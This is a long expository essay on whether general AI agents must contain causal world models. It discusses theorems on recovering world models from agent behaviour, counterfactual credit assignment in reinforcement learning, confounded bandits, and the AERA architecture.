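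The 2025 theorem covers only agents that never act at random and always know the state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. For agents that act at random, the new theorem requires a failure rate below one half. Otherwise an agent could flip a coin between "at most r" and "more than r" every time. It would succeed at least half as often as the best policy, but its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. For P = 0.5, depth 51 and no failures beyond the unavoidable ones, the largest possible error rises from 0.10 to about 0.18.

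The same guarantee holds when the agent cannot fully observe the state, even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes admits that this is counterintuitive and attributes it to how the theorem defines goals. The goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. There is also no time limit, so the agent can wander at random until it has pressed the button in the right room often enough. Only its first choice requires knowledge. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it could succeed without knowing the hidden states, and a penalty for slowness might also make the result false. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about most real agents with limited senses, because they have to act on what they observe and have limited time.

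Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The goal of opening the door exactly 10 times in 25 attempts can be met by any of 3,268,760 sequences of successes and failures. In the simpler version, the agent chooses between two sequences. If it would rather try for three successes in a row than two failures in a row, then P³ is at least (1 − P)², so P must be at least 0.57. Many such comparisons locate P more precisely than the original method at the same depth, if that depth is large and the agent does not act at random.

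*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) drops the requirement that the agent do well at every goal and assumes only that it does well on average over a set of test goals. This is much more realistic, because even a good agent may fail badly at a few tasks. If an agent sees the full state and meets this weaker requirement, roughly correct probabilities for the effects of its actions can still be recovered from its choices. These probabilities do not in general determine counterfactuals, even if the agent is perfect.

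When some of the state is hidden, simple bets reveal less. A person who bets on rain will make the same bet whether the chance is 60 or 90 percent. Nayebi therefore has the agent choose between a bet on an event and a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning, and varies that chance. This recovers the event's probability, much as varying q did in the earlier example. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, a perfect agent's choices give the probability with a typical error of at most 0.05.

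Nayebi also proves that such an agent must have a memory. Suppose the agent stands in front of a closed door. In one case it saw someone lock the door earlier, and in the other it saw someone unlock it. The door opens 20 percent of the time in the first case and 80 percent in the second. If the agent's memory is the same in both cases, it will bet the same way in both. However it bets, its success rate will fall short of the best possible by an average of 37.5 percent. An agent with lower regret must therefore remember something that distinguishes the two cases.

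### Whether someone has to tell the agent what changed

In Richens and Everitt's theorem, the agent receives a description of each change, such as the value of q. Real agents usually have to detect changes through their senses. Richens and Everitt reply that this makes the task harder, so it cannot require less knowledge. An agent that can adapt without a description could also adapt with one by ignoring it, so the theorem applies to that agent too.

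The reply is correct, but the agents it covers may be very rare. In the betting example, an agent that did not know q and saw nothing before it bet could not know when to switch. Nobody could build an agent that always met the regret limit under those conditions, however much it knew about X and Y.

The reply also depends on the agent adapting immediately. An agent that relearned by trial and error after every change could eventually reach low regret in each new environment, even if it knew nothing about causes beforehand. For such an agent, the theorem implies only that the original training data combined with the new data from all the changed environments determine the causal model. The theorem is therefore compatible with a version of Brooks's view in which an agent keeps checking the world instead of predicting it, and makes mistakes after every change.

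In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that are not told about the change. They prove that if two environments call for different actions at the same place, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must reach that place with a different memory in each. As in the 2025 theorem, the agents' actions can affect the environment. Yamin and colleagues also report that Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the 2024 theorem to decisions that affect the environment, which removes one of the theorem's main restrictions.

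To illustrate their result, Yamin and colleagues built a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork. The agent knows whether its goal is at the end of the upper or the lower arm. But in one of the two environments the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the agent can find out whether they are swapped only by trying one. They trained each type of agent eight times.

| Agent | Reached the goal |
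|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Remembers a few recent steps | 88% |
| Learned memory of the whole attempt, two versions | 75% and 78% |
| No memory, but knows whether the controls are swapped | 100% |

The agent without memory did worse than the 50 percent expected from picking an arm at random, because it often hovered at the fork. Yamin and colleagues then tested whether a simple program could identify an agent's environment from its internal state. At the first visit to the fork, the program did no better than chance, because the agent had not yet tried the vertical controls. On later visits, it was right 97 to 100 percent of the time for agents with memory, but only half the time for the agent without memory.

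An agent with a learned memory reached the goal only 78 percent of the time even when it knew whether the controls were swapped. This type of agent was probably harder to train, so missing information does not explain all the differences in success. The tests of the internal states are therefore better evidence for the theorem than the success rates.

An agent can remember which environment it is in without having a model of that environment. Yamin and colleagues prove that a world model can also be extracted from an agent's memory, but their proof comes close to assuming its conclusion, because they assume that the memory already contains enough information to predict the value of many goals that depend on what each action does next.

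### How broad the agent's abilities have to be

The 2024 theorem requires an extreme level of performance from the agent. An experimenter can mix interventions to give the environment any combination of probabilities, and the agent must do well under all of them. No person could do this, since adults misjudged many of the links even in the small devices that Bramley and colleagues used.

Richens and Everitt expect agents that can handle fewer changes to have less complete causal knowledge, but they do not prove this. Nayebi's theorems clarify the connection, because they imply that an agent needs only the information its test goals depend on. The old shop manager, for example, would need to know what an unmatched price rise does only if something could force one, such as an owner who insisted on higher prices in some months.

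This matters for Pearl's claim because AGI only has to handle about the same range of tasks as people do. People cope with many unfamiliar changes without starting over, so the theorems give good reason to think that AGI would need a lot of causal information. But the theorems do not show that it would need a complete or very accurate causal model, since people manage without one.

The theorems also do not cover every kind of change. The theorem in the 2024 paper covers changes to how existing variables behave, but not the addition of a new variable, such as a second competitor across the street, or a change in the agent's payoff. The 2025 theorem covers new goals, but assumes that the environment's probabilities never change.

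### Containing a model and using it

All of these proofs extract a model from what the agent does. This shows that the agent's policy contains the information in the model, but not that the agent consults anything like a model when it decides. For example, an agent might have only a table listing the right bet for every q from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, where the right bet is on 1 up to 0.37 and on 0 from 0.38. Anyone can calculate from this table that P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is between 0.79 and 0.81, but the agent only looks up q and reads off the bet.

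Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense. Their method recovers the true probabilities of the environment, which may differ from those the agent represents internally. The method can also miss knowledge, because an agent with an excellent model might plan so badly that its behaviour does not reflect that model.

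In the 2024 proof, the experimenter also chooses the variables. One experimenter might describe a patient by salt intake and blood pressure, and another by diet and risk of heart disease. If a doctor makes good decisions under every change that either experimenter describes, each experimenter can extract a correct causal graph, but the two graphs will differ. At most one is likely to resemble how the doctor thinks, and perhaps neither does.

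A table soon becomes impractical. If the environment has ten yes-or-no variables, and an outsider can turn each one on, turn it off or leave it alone, there are 59,049 combinations, not counting mixtures of them. A causal graph with a few arrows into each variable would take far less space, and the agent could use it to work out the right decision for combinations it had never met. An agent with limited memory and experience therefore has a strong practical reason to store something like a graph. But this argument is only about efficiency, and the theorems apply equally to an agent with an enormous table.

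## Whether an agent needs counterfactuals to correct its own errors

After a mistake, an agent can ask an interventional question about what will work next time, or a counterfactual one about what would have happened in that particular case had it acted otherwise. Pearl ties self-improvement to the counterfactual question. The theorems on recovering world models show only that competent agents have information about the effects of their actions, which is not always enough to answer counterfactual questions.

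### Two machines with the same odds

Imagine a slot machine with a left and a right button. In every round it secretly tosses a fair coin U, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Y is 1 if the player wins and 0 if not. The machine could work in either of two ways:

- Plain machine: Y ← U, whichever button the player presses.
- Reversing machine: Y ← U for the left button, and Y ← 1 − U for the right button.

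On both machines, each button wins half the time. A player who never sees the coin could press the buttons in any pattern for years without finding out which machine they were using.

Now suppose the player presses left and loses. The coin must have landed tails. On the plain machine, the right button would have lost too, but on the reversing machine it would have won. The player knows everything about the effects of pressing each button but still cannot tell whether pressing left was a mistake.

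Nayebi uses a pair of models like these to prove that competent behaviour does not in general reveal counterfactuals, even if the agent chooses perfectly on every test goal. Counterfactuals also require a structural causal model that specifies the hidden factors and how the same hidden factor would have affected the outcome under each action. The one exception is when the current state and the action fully determine what happens next. No hidden factors then affect the outcome, so an agent that knows the effects of its actions can also work out what a different action would have done.

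The proof limits what an observer can conclude from good choices. An agent could still know the answer some other way, for example because an engineer has shown it the machine's wiring.

### When the odds are enough

On these machines the missing knowledge doesn't help, because the next round has a new coin. Someone who lost on the reversing machine has reason for regret and someone who lost on the plain machine doesn't, but both have a one in two chance in the next round whatever they press. If chance factors are redrawn each time, the best action is the one with the highest average payoff in the situation the agent can see, and knowing how chance turned out last time doesn't change which action that is. This applies to Charlie, the pricing program, if the competitor decides afresh each month.

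The situation is different if the hidden factor persists between plays. Suppose the machine tosses its coin once each morning and keeps the result all day. A player who loses with the left button should switch if the machine is the reversing kind, and will then win for the rest of the day, but switching won't help if it is the plain kind. In either case, the right button will win now if and only if it would have won on the play the player lost.

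Yet the player can still do without the counterfactual by pressing the right button and seeing what happens. For a more serious example, suppose two drugs for a chronic illness each help half of all patients. Separate trials of the drugs can't show whether they help the same half or opposite halves, which a doctor needs to know when a patient hasn't responded to one of them. But researchers can find out by giving the second drug to patients for whom the first has failed, which is an ordinary intervention on a selected group. With counterfactual knowledge, the doctor wouldn't need that trial. Such knowledge matters most when a trial is dangerous or the agent gets only one more attempt.

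### The greedy casino

An agent's own first impulse can also carry information about a hidden factor. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, imagine a casino that has studied its customers. Sober gamblers head for machine 1 when the machines' lights are off and machine 2 when they are blinking. Drunk gamblers do the reverse. The gamblers don't know this about themselves, but the machines detect drunkenness and set their payouts accordingly. The four combinations (drunk or sober, lights blinking or off) are equally common.

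| Gambler | Lights | First impulse | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Off | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their impulse win 10 percent of the time when sober and 20 percent when drunk, an average of 15 percent on either machine. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30 percent. To check, inspectors send random customers to random machines. Machine 1 then pays out (10 + 50 + 40 + 20) / 4 = 30 percent of the time. Machine 2 does too, so the casino passes.

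Both kinds of data make the machines look identical. But a gambler who notices an impulse and plays the other machine wins 50 percent of the time when sober and 40 percent when drunk, an average of 45 percent. The rule that Bareinboim and colleagues propose is to choose the machine a that maximises

E[Y_{X = a} | X = x]

This is the average payout the gambler would get from machine a, given that they were about to play machine x. It is called the regret decision criterion because the gambler compares obeying the impulse to play x with disobeying it.

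With two machines, the figure of 45 percent follows from the other two without anyone trying the rule. Half of the people whom the inspectors sent to machine 2 would have gone there anyway, and they won 15 percent of the time. The other half had been heading for machine 1. If they won a share q of the time, then

0.30 = ½ × 0.15 + ½ × q

so q is 0.45. Watching and experimenting each miss something that the two together reveal.

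Bareinboim and colleagues simulated three learners over 1,000 plays and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. All three used Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, given the results so far. They also tested a second casino, where machine 1 wins more often in the records of ordinary gamblers (40 percent against 15), but machine 2 wins slightly more often in a randomised test (37.5 percent against 35). Going against the impulse is best there too. The table gives each learner's regret, which is the average number of wins lost compared with the best possible play.

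| Learner | Greedy casino | Second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the impulse | 150.5 | 83.6 |
| Treats the impulse as one more observation | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| Also uses the records of ordinary gamblers | 0.9 | 4.7 |

The learner that ignores the impulse does no better than the inspectors' coin flips. It wins 30 percent of the time instead of 45, or 150 fewer wins in 1,000 plays. More practice doesn't help, because its regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of plays, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

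It is doubtful that this makes counterfactuals necessary. The learner in the middle row removes more than 80 percent of the regret in both casinos by ordinary trial and error, with the impulse as an input. In *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward*, Skalnes (2022) makes the point formally by recasting the counterfactual choice as an intervention whose rule takes the agent's natural inclination as input. The gambler has not acted yet, so he doesn't have to imagine a different past. Bareinboim and colleagues reply that not every variable can be treated as context, and that deciding which ones are legitimate takes causal understanding. That is a good reason for the learner's designer to think causally, but the learner itself only has to pause before acting and record what it was about to do.

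In principle, an agent cannot do worse by pausing to consider its impulse before acting, because it can always ignore the impulse. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) proves that the best ordinary intervention never beats the best choice that takes the impulse into account. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this approach to sequences of decisions with hidden confounders.

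An impulse is informative only if something the agent can't otherwise see has influenced it. If a program's first choice depends entirely on its recorded inputs, that choice gives the program no new information. The approach is more useful for a program that advises people. Suppose Charlie can't see the competitor's prices, but the old manager still works at the shop and can. If the manager is inclined to raise the price, Charlie can infer that the competitor has raised its own, and should follow the manager's inclination. Charlie would have to learn from results whether to follow an impulse, as with the manager's, or go against it, as with the gambler's.

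### When a model takes its own actions as evidence

One way to build an agent is to train a model to predict what an expert does, then let it act on its own predictions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) shows how this can go wrong. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on records of the expert correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize.

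As a spectator, the model does well. When it sees the expert open box 1, it infers that the prize is there:

P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

Then the model has to choose a box itself, with no information about where the prize is, and it picks box 1 at random. If it treats that choice like one of the expert's, the same calculation gives a prize a probability of 1, when the true probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The prize's location is a confounder in the records because it determined both the expert's choice and the result, but it did not affect the model's choice.

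The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention. That cuts the arrow from the prize's location to the choice, so the choice carries no information about the location:

P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = P(prize in 1) = ½

The result of an action is still good evidence. When the model updates its beliefs, it uses what it observes after acting and leaves out the probability that an expert would have acted that way.

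Over several rounds, the error can stop an agent from learning from failure at all. Take two slot machines, with invented figures. The better one pays out 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, and the expert plays the better one 80 percent of the time. The model starts with no idea which is better, plays machine A and loses. It should now give A a 30 percent chance of being the better machine. But if it also counts its own choice as evidence, the result is

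(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

The loss has made the agent more confident in A. After a second loss on A, its confidence is 75 percent, when it should be 16 percent.

Ortega and colleagues show six short runs of a similar problem with five machines. In three of them, the model treated its own actions as evidence. It never played the best machine in one run, winning five of 20 rounds. It happened to settle on the best machine in another, and mostly played a wrong one in the third. In the other three runs, a corrected version tried several machines and was mostly playing the best one by the end. These runs only illustrate the pattern, but the calculation explains it.

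To apply the remedy, a designer has to know the causal structure. If someone always put the prize in the chosen box after the choice was made, the model would be right to be certain. The problem also shrinks when the model can see nearly everything the expert saw, because its own choice then adds little information about the situation. Conventional reinforcement learning avoids the mistake altogether because it treats the agent's actions as inputs to the environment rather than as evidence about it. Ortega and colleagues add that ordinary supervised training can teach a model to treat data as evidence, using error signals based on what actually happened, or as interventions, using counterfactual error signals.

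People may have a similar safeguard. When the brain sends a command to a muscle, it also sends a copy to the sensory system, so that the person doesn't mistake their own movement for something happening to them. Ortega and colleagues mention the hypothesis that this is why people can't tickle themselves.

An agent without this safeguard can't learn reliably from its mistakes. But the safeguard requires only the distinction between seeing and doing, which belongs to the intervention level. The corrected model doesn't have to compute what the other box would have contained.

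### Separating skill from luck

Counterfactuals have a clearer use in speeding up learning. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a program completes a whole attempt, or episode, and then adjusts the probability of every action it took in proportion to

G − V

where G is the total reward that followed the action and V is the reward the program had expected. This works on average, but it gives actions credit for whatever came after them.

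Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Alice, who joins a football game with strangers. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is excellent and the team wins. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and Alice expected an even game, then V, the expected score, was 0. The rule therefore gives all her actions a credit of 1, reinforcing even her mistakes. If she later takes Megan's skill into account and raises the expected chance of winning to, say, 95 percent, V becomes 0.9 and the credit falls to 0.1.

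The revised expectation must leave out anything that Alice's own play caused. If it included the chances she created, she would treat her own contribution as expected and learn nothing from it. Mesnard and colleagues therefore train one network to extract information from the whole episode that helps predict the reward, and another to predict the agent's action from that information. Training penalizes the first network whenever the information improves the second network's prediction, so the information that remains should mostly reflect luck.

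Their main test is a game with three rooms. The first has a key, which earns nothing when picked up. The second has ten apples that earn points, and the third has a door that earns one point when opened with the key. In the hard version, all the apples in an episode are worth either 1 point or 10, at random, so the total can differ by 90 points for reasons unrelated to the key. A standard method needed about three billion steps before it opened the door 80 percent of the time. The counterfactual method reached that rate much sooner. When apples were always worth one point, both methods solved the game perfectly. In a simpler task with almost no noise, the counterfactual method did worse than the standard one because it attributed some effects of the agent's actions to chance.

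Mesnard and colleagues prove that, with suitable hindsight information, their adjustment leaves the average update unchanged and never makes the credit noisier. An agent without the adjustment therefore learns toward the same policy, but more slowly. They also note that the usual estimates of an action's value are interventional, since they concern what would happen if the agent took that action.

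Credit assignment is not counterfactual merely because it uses the outcome. The method in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) estimates how relevant an action was, given the outcome that followed, but it can fail to distinguish a skilful sequence of actions from a lucky one when both end in the same state. According to *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), a 2023 method called COCOA reduces this error by measuring an action's contribution to the rewarding event rather than to the state in which the reward arrived.

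*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* tests the distinction with a game of 100 steps. The agent's first action leads either to a branch where its last action decides the reward or to one where a coin toss decides it. Several older methods matched or beat the new one without added noise, but the new method did best and converged fastest when random noise was added to every reward. It had to simulate one alternative episode for each real one, but it needed at most a quarter as many episodes.

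In a second game, the agent must make up to 25 correct moves in a row, while a smaller immediate reward is available at every step. All methods began with one successful episode to learn from. Every other method had failed by the time the chain reached 15 steps, while the new method kept learning, though less reliably on the longest chains. It worked only when combined with a technique that replays the most important parts of past episodes. It also simulated 16 alternatives per episode, so it needed fewer episodes but not less total computation.

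The counterfactuals in this method are partly a matter of choice. The simulation keeps the luck of the real episode when the agent takes the same action in the same state, and draws new luck otherwise. After a loss with the left button of the slot machine, it would give the right button a one in two chance of having won. That is wrong for the plain machine, where the chance is zero, and for the reversing machine, where it is one. But counterfactual credit can help an agent learn even when the counterfactuals are false. This method still leads to the best policy, because the best policy depends only on the odds, which are the same in all three cases.

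### Replaying an episode with the same luck

Computer programs have an advantage over people here, because some of the randomness behind their choices is recorded. In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) train language models to answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. The search tool and the grading never vary, so the only randomness is in how the model picks its words. The model adds a random number to each candidate word's score and picks the word with the highest total, so the same random numbers lead to the same choices.

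To judge a search query, Surio and colleagues replace it with another and let the model continue to a new answer. If they draw fresh random numbers, they learn what tends to happen after the other query, which is an interventional result. To get the counterfactual, what would have happened in this episode, they reuse the original numbers. They label these by turn and line so later turns still get the right ones even if the new query is longer.

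Suppose a query makes no difference and the model answers correctly half the time. If the two runs use fresh numbers, they will disagree half the time, and the query will get credit or blame at random. Reusing the old numbers makes the runs usually agree, so the query correctly gets no credit. Both methods are right on average. But if the difference between two queries becomes ten times smaller, finding the better one takes about a hundred times as many pairs of runs with fresh numbers. With replay, it takes about ten times as many, provided the worse query rarely wins by luck.

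In the experiments, replaying reduced the share of decisions credited in the wrong direction from 21.7 to 6.9 percent. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on seven question sets for a smaller and a larger model.

| Training method | Text generated in training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same credit for every step (GRPO) | 1× | 37.4 | 42.0 |
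| The same, with twice the text | 2× | 38.1 | 42.7 |
| Alternatives with fresh luck (CRR) | 1.7× | 40.3 | 44.3 |
| Alternatives with the same luck | 1.7× | 42.7 | 46.5 |

The new method beats GRPO by 5.3 and 4.5 points, but roughly half of each gain comes simply from trying alternatives. Keeping the randomness fixed accounts for at most 2.4 and 2.2 points, since the new method also chooses more carefully which decisions to test. That is a real improvement for the same amount of text, but few agents outside a computer could copy the method, because nobody can rerun a conversation or a market with the same random events.

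Other methods use a language model to simulate how the episode might have gone instead of rerunning it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of this work, warns that such counterfactuals are only as good as the model that generates them, and that the result alone doesn't show whether an action contributed to it or the agent was lucky.

### Assigning blame

Some questions are about a particular past case, and knowing the odds cannot answer them. If the shop's owner wants to know whether Charlie's price rise caused the losses in March, learning that such rises lose sales half the time doesn't help. Pearl told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that he expects regret and responsibility to become part of AGI through counterfactual logic.

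The question arises in practice for teams of AI agents, which often get a single reward for joint work. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) credits each agent with the difference between the team's reward and the reward the team would have earned without that agent. This identifies an agent that contributed nothing. But if two agents independently find the right answer, both get zero credit, because removing either one leaves the reward unchanged. The same problem arises when two billiard balls are each sufficient to cause an outcome and one is removed.

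Shapley values, which give the counterfactual Shapley method its name, avoid this by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined the team. Whichever of the two agents joins first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each gets an average of a half.

Blame also depends on what the action is compared with. In a small maze, *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* divides the credit for 13 moves that fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Nearly every move gets a similar share if the comparison is with an agent that moves at random. If the comparison is instead with an agent that already knows the way but ignores walls, the moves after the door get almost no credit, because that agent would have made them anyway. Neither division is correct in itself, so whoever assigns blame has to decide what the agent could reasonably have been expected to do.

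### Pearl's "level one and three-fourths"

Mackenzie also asked Pearl whether reinforcement learning lets a machine reach the second level, intervention. Pearl put it at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program can learn from many games that one move leads to checkmate more often than another. But he said it cannot infer anything about a third move it has never tried, or predict what will happen if it makes both of the first two, because that would require a causal model.

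This is accurate for a learner that keeps a separate score for each action, but it understates what learners can do when they build a model of how their environment responds. EfficientZero, an Atari program that plans with a learned model, can evaluate a sequence of moves it has never played by predicting the result of each move in turn. Chess programs that look ahead using the rules do the same. The probabilities that Nayebi recovers from a competent agent's choices are also knowledge at the second level, assuming that choosing an action amounts to an intervention. That assumption fails for gamblers who follow their impulses in the greedy casino, because the hidden factors that shape their choices also set their odds.

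Pearl's objection still applies to combinations of actions. If neither of two blocks lights a blicket detector alone, the detector may need both at once, or it may not respond to them at all. A model that contains only the results of single tests is consistent with both possibilities. To predict the combination without trying it, a learner has to assume something about how causes combine. A causal model supplies that assumption, which may be wrong.

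Chess is an odd example for Pearl to choose, because its rules involve no chance. A program that knows the rules can work out the exact position a different move would have produced, which is the exception in Nayebi's result. Only the opponent's reply is uncertain, and even that can be replayed if the opponent is another program whose random numbers were recorded.

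## Systems built to learn and revise explicit causal models

A program that stores its causal model as a list of separate cause-effect statements can, in principle, trace a bad prediction to one statement and repair only that statement. Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University has worked for more than a decade on such a system, AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture), which he first built with Eric Nivel and colleagues at several European universities and institutes. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) assumes that a real agent never has enough knowledge, time or memory, so AERA treats everything it learns as provisional.

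### How AERA proposes, tests and repairs models

AERA starts from a small "seed" that its designers write by hand. *Cumulative Learning With Causal-Relational Models* (Thórisson and Talbot, 2018) states that the seed needs at least one goal, one action, one model that links the goal to something observable, and one model that acts on something the system can change.

Each model has a left side and a right side, and predicts that the right will follow the left. Suppose that Charlie, the pricing program, ran on AERA and could see the competitor's prices. The cycle would go like this:

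1. Observe. Charlie watches the old manager raise the price, and sales hold.
2. Propose. It creates the model "price rise → sales hold", because one event came before the other.
3. Chain forward. When something matches the left side of a model, the system predicts the right side. That prediction can trigger other models.
4. Chain backward. When a goal matches the right side, the left side becomes a sub-goal. The system repeats this until it reaches an action it can take.
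5. Compare. The system checks each prediction and updates the model's score, which is its number of correct uses divided by its total uses. If two models fit a situation, the system prefers the one with the higher score.
6. Amend. Charlie raises the price alone and sales fall, so it creates narrower models, "matched price rise → sales hold" and "unmatched price rise → sales fall". After a success, it tries removing a condition to make the model more general. It can also compress a chain of models into one to save computing time.

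The system compares each new version's predictions with those of the original model, then adopts the new version if its predictions are better and deletes it if they aren't. It eventually discards established models that keep failing.

Because AERA uses the same models for prediction and planning, it can sometimes tell a cause from a correlation. Thórisson and Talbot consider an event A that causes both B and C, which always appear together. For a system that only observes, the model "B → C" predicts C perfectly. But if the system tries to prevent C by removing B, C happens anyway, and this failure counts against the model. Eventually only "A → B" and "A → C" should remain.

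This works only if the system can change B by itself. Deleting "B → C" can also discard a good predictor. For example, a barometer needle helps predict the weather even though turning it by hand doesn't change the weather. AERA could keep the model and use it only when nobody has touched the needle, provided it can observe whether anyone has. Thórisson and Talbot also cite the good regulator theorem as proof that an efficient learner must model its environment, but the theorem is too weak to show this.

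AERA can also examine its own behavior, an ability Pearl considers essential. It records each use of a model as a new input, so it can learn when its own predictions and plans tend to fail. The designers do not let it rewrite the part that manages its motivations, because it might then remove the limits they set.

### What AERA learned from watching interviews

*Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2014) describes two versions of a task in which an AERA agent called S1 watched two people hold a mock television interview as avatars in a virtual room.

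In the simpler version, the interviewer asked the other person to pick up coloured blocks and put them somewhere else. After watching for about two and a half minutes, S1 could play either role and made no mistakes in ten minutes of live interaction. It had learned that "there" goes with a pointing gesture and that "it" means the object under discussion.

In the harder version, both people spoke, using a vocabulary of 100 words to discuss recycling cans, bottles and other objects. After watching for about 20 hours, S1 performed both roles without error, though it took turns slightly more slowly than people do.

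S1's designers didn't give it a grammar, but its seed contained a good deal of other knowledge. In the simpler version, this included commands such as "grab" and "point at", models of what those commands do, and categories such as colour and object type. They also supplied goals such as pleasing the interviewer, which meant getting a "thank you" or a new question. In the harder version, they filtered the speech recogniser's output so that S1 received only the 100 words.

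S1 learned the simpler task in under three minutes, which is impressive, but its perfect record afterwards partly reflects the experimenters' decision to let it keep watching until it stopped making mistakes. They also tested no other system on the task. S1 only had to reproduce what people did, so the experiments do not show whether it had distinguished causes from events that regularly follow one another. Thórisson and Talbot's argument for how AERA makes this distinction depends on the system acting, whereas S1 learned the interviews by watching.

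Nivel and colleagues acknowledge that AERA learned only when one of its predictions failed or it reached a goal unexpectedly, and that it had difficulty with hidden causes. According to its website, AERA is still under development.

### Using analogy to grasp a new object

AERA's planner could originally use a model only when the situation met all of its conditions. Sheikhlar and Thórisson (2024), in *Causal Generalization via Goal-Driven Analogy*, let it use a partial match when a goal requires one. They taught a simulated robot arm to open its fingers slightly for a small cube and wide for a large one. They then gave it objects with new shapes, including a large sphere, which it handled as follows:

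1. The goal is for the hand to hold the sphere. This matches the right side of the wide-grip model, "hand holds object".
2. The system compares the model's four conditions with the scene. Three match, including the large size, but the sphere is not a cube.
3. It creates a new version of the model without the cube condition. Its confidence in the new version is its confidence in the old one multiplied by the share of conditions that match. If the old model has never failed, this is 1 × ¾ = 0.75.
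4. It predicts that the wide grip will work, and tries it. Success raises the new version's score and failure lowers it.

If the narrow-grip model has the same kind of conditions, only two of its four match, because size and shape are both wrong. Its confidence would be 0.5, so the arm should choose the wide grip.

The method keeps familiar conditions, which may not be the ones that matter. All the new objects had unfamiliar shapes and familiar sizes, and size happened to determine the right grip. If the arm had been given a medium-sized cube, each grip would have matched three of the four conditions. The system would have dropped size, the one property it needed, and would have had to learn from failed attempts. Sheikhlar and Thórisson did not compare the method with any other and left its use outside simulation to future work.

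### Changing the space of hypotheses

AERA can add and remove conditions, but it builds its models from the kinds of facts and functions that its designers supplied. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, argues that a general intelligence must be able to go beyond what its designers supplied. Thomas calls an error unreachable if the learner cannot correct it with anything in its hypothesis space, the set of explanations it can express.

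Suppose Charlie has no variable for the competitor's price. It can learn that price rises lose sales half the time, and a hundred more months of data will only make it more certain of that figure. It will never predict which price rises will lose sales. Once it adds the missing variable, it can predict every case, but it could not have found that variable by revising its beliefs about the variables it already had.

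Only part of the proposal consists of formal results. Thomas restates Pearl's standard result that observations do not in general determine the effects of interventions, and adds two related propositions about Bayesian updating without formally proving them. The first is that a Bayesian model of observations alone does not determine the effects of interventions without an added rule for what an intervention changes. The second is that if two such rules fit the observations equally well, further observations cannot favour either.

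These propositions are plausible but narrow. A Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are causal graphs can learn from interventions, as the models of blicket experiments do. The propositions show that a learner needs some source of causal assumptions, but not that it must be able to invent new ones without limit.

Another result concerns catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. If the network takes a small training step of size η on task B, its error on task A changes by about

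−η × ⟨g_A, g_B⟩

Here g_A and g_B are the gradients, the directions in which each task's error rises fastest, and the brackets denote their inner product, which measures how far they point the same way. If the tasks use separate mechanisms with separate parameters, the inner product is zero and, to a first approximation, the step causes no forgetting. This follows almost directly from assuming separate parameters, but it is difficult to train a network that has them.

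Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, proposes a way to write causal models as constraints. Each constraint has an "energy", a penalty for breaking it, and the model settles on the values with the lowest total. For the shop, where C, X and Y stand for the competitor's price rise, the shop's price rise and lost sales, the energy could be

(X − C)² + (Y − X(1 − C))²

To represent do(X = 1), one deletes the first term and fixes X at 1. The energy is then lowest at Y = 1 − C, the same answer as before. Thomas proves that these models agree with ordinary structural causal models under certain conditions, but leaves experiments to future work.

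The rest is a research programme that defines AGI as a system that can create and improve explanations without limit. It calls for machines that propose new variables and mechanisms and then criticise them. Thomas offers ways to diagnose faulty models but no procedure for inventing a variable, and does not claim to have solved open-ended intelligence.

Thomas also argues that language models have a closed hypothesis space, because training only adjusts numbers within a fixed architecture. But a general-purpose computer has fixed circuits too, and it can run programs that nobody has yet written. A network that could describe a new variable in words and reason with it might move beyond its old hypotheses without changing its architecture.

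### A neural agent that chooses its own interventions

*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural agent built for environments where the causal graph depends on the situation. For example, pushing a door opens it only if it is unlocked. The agent learns several graphs and a rule for when each applies.

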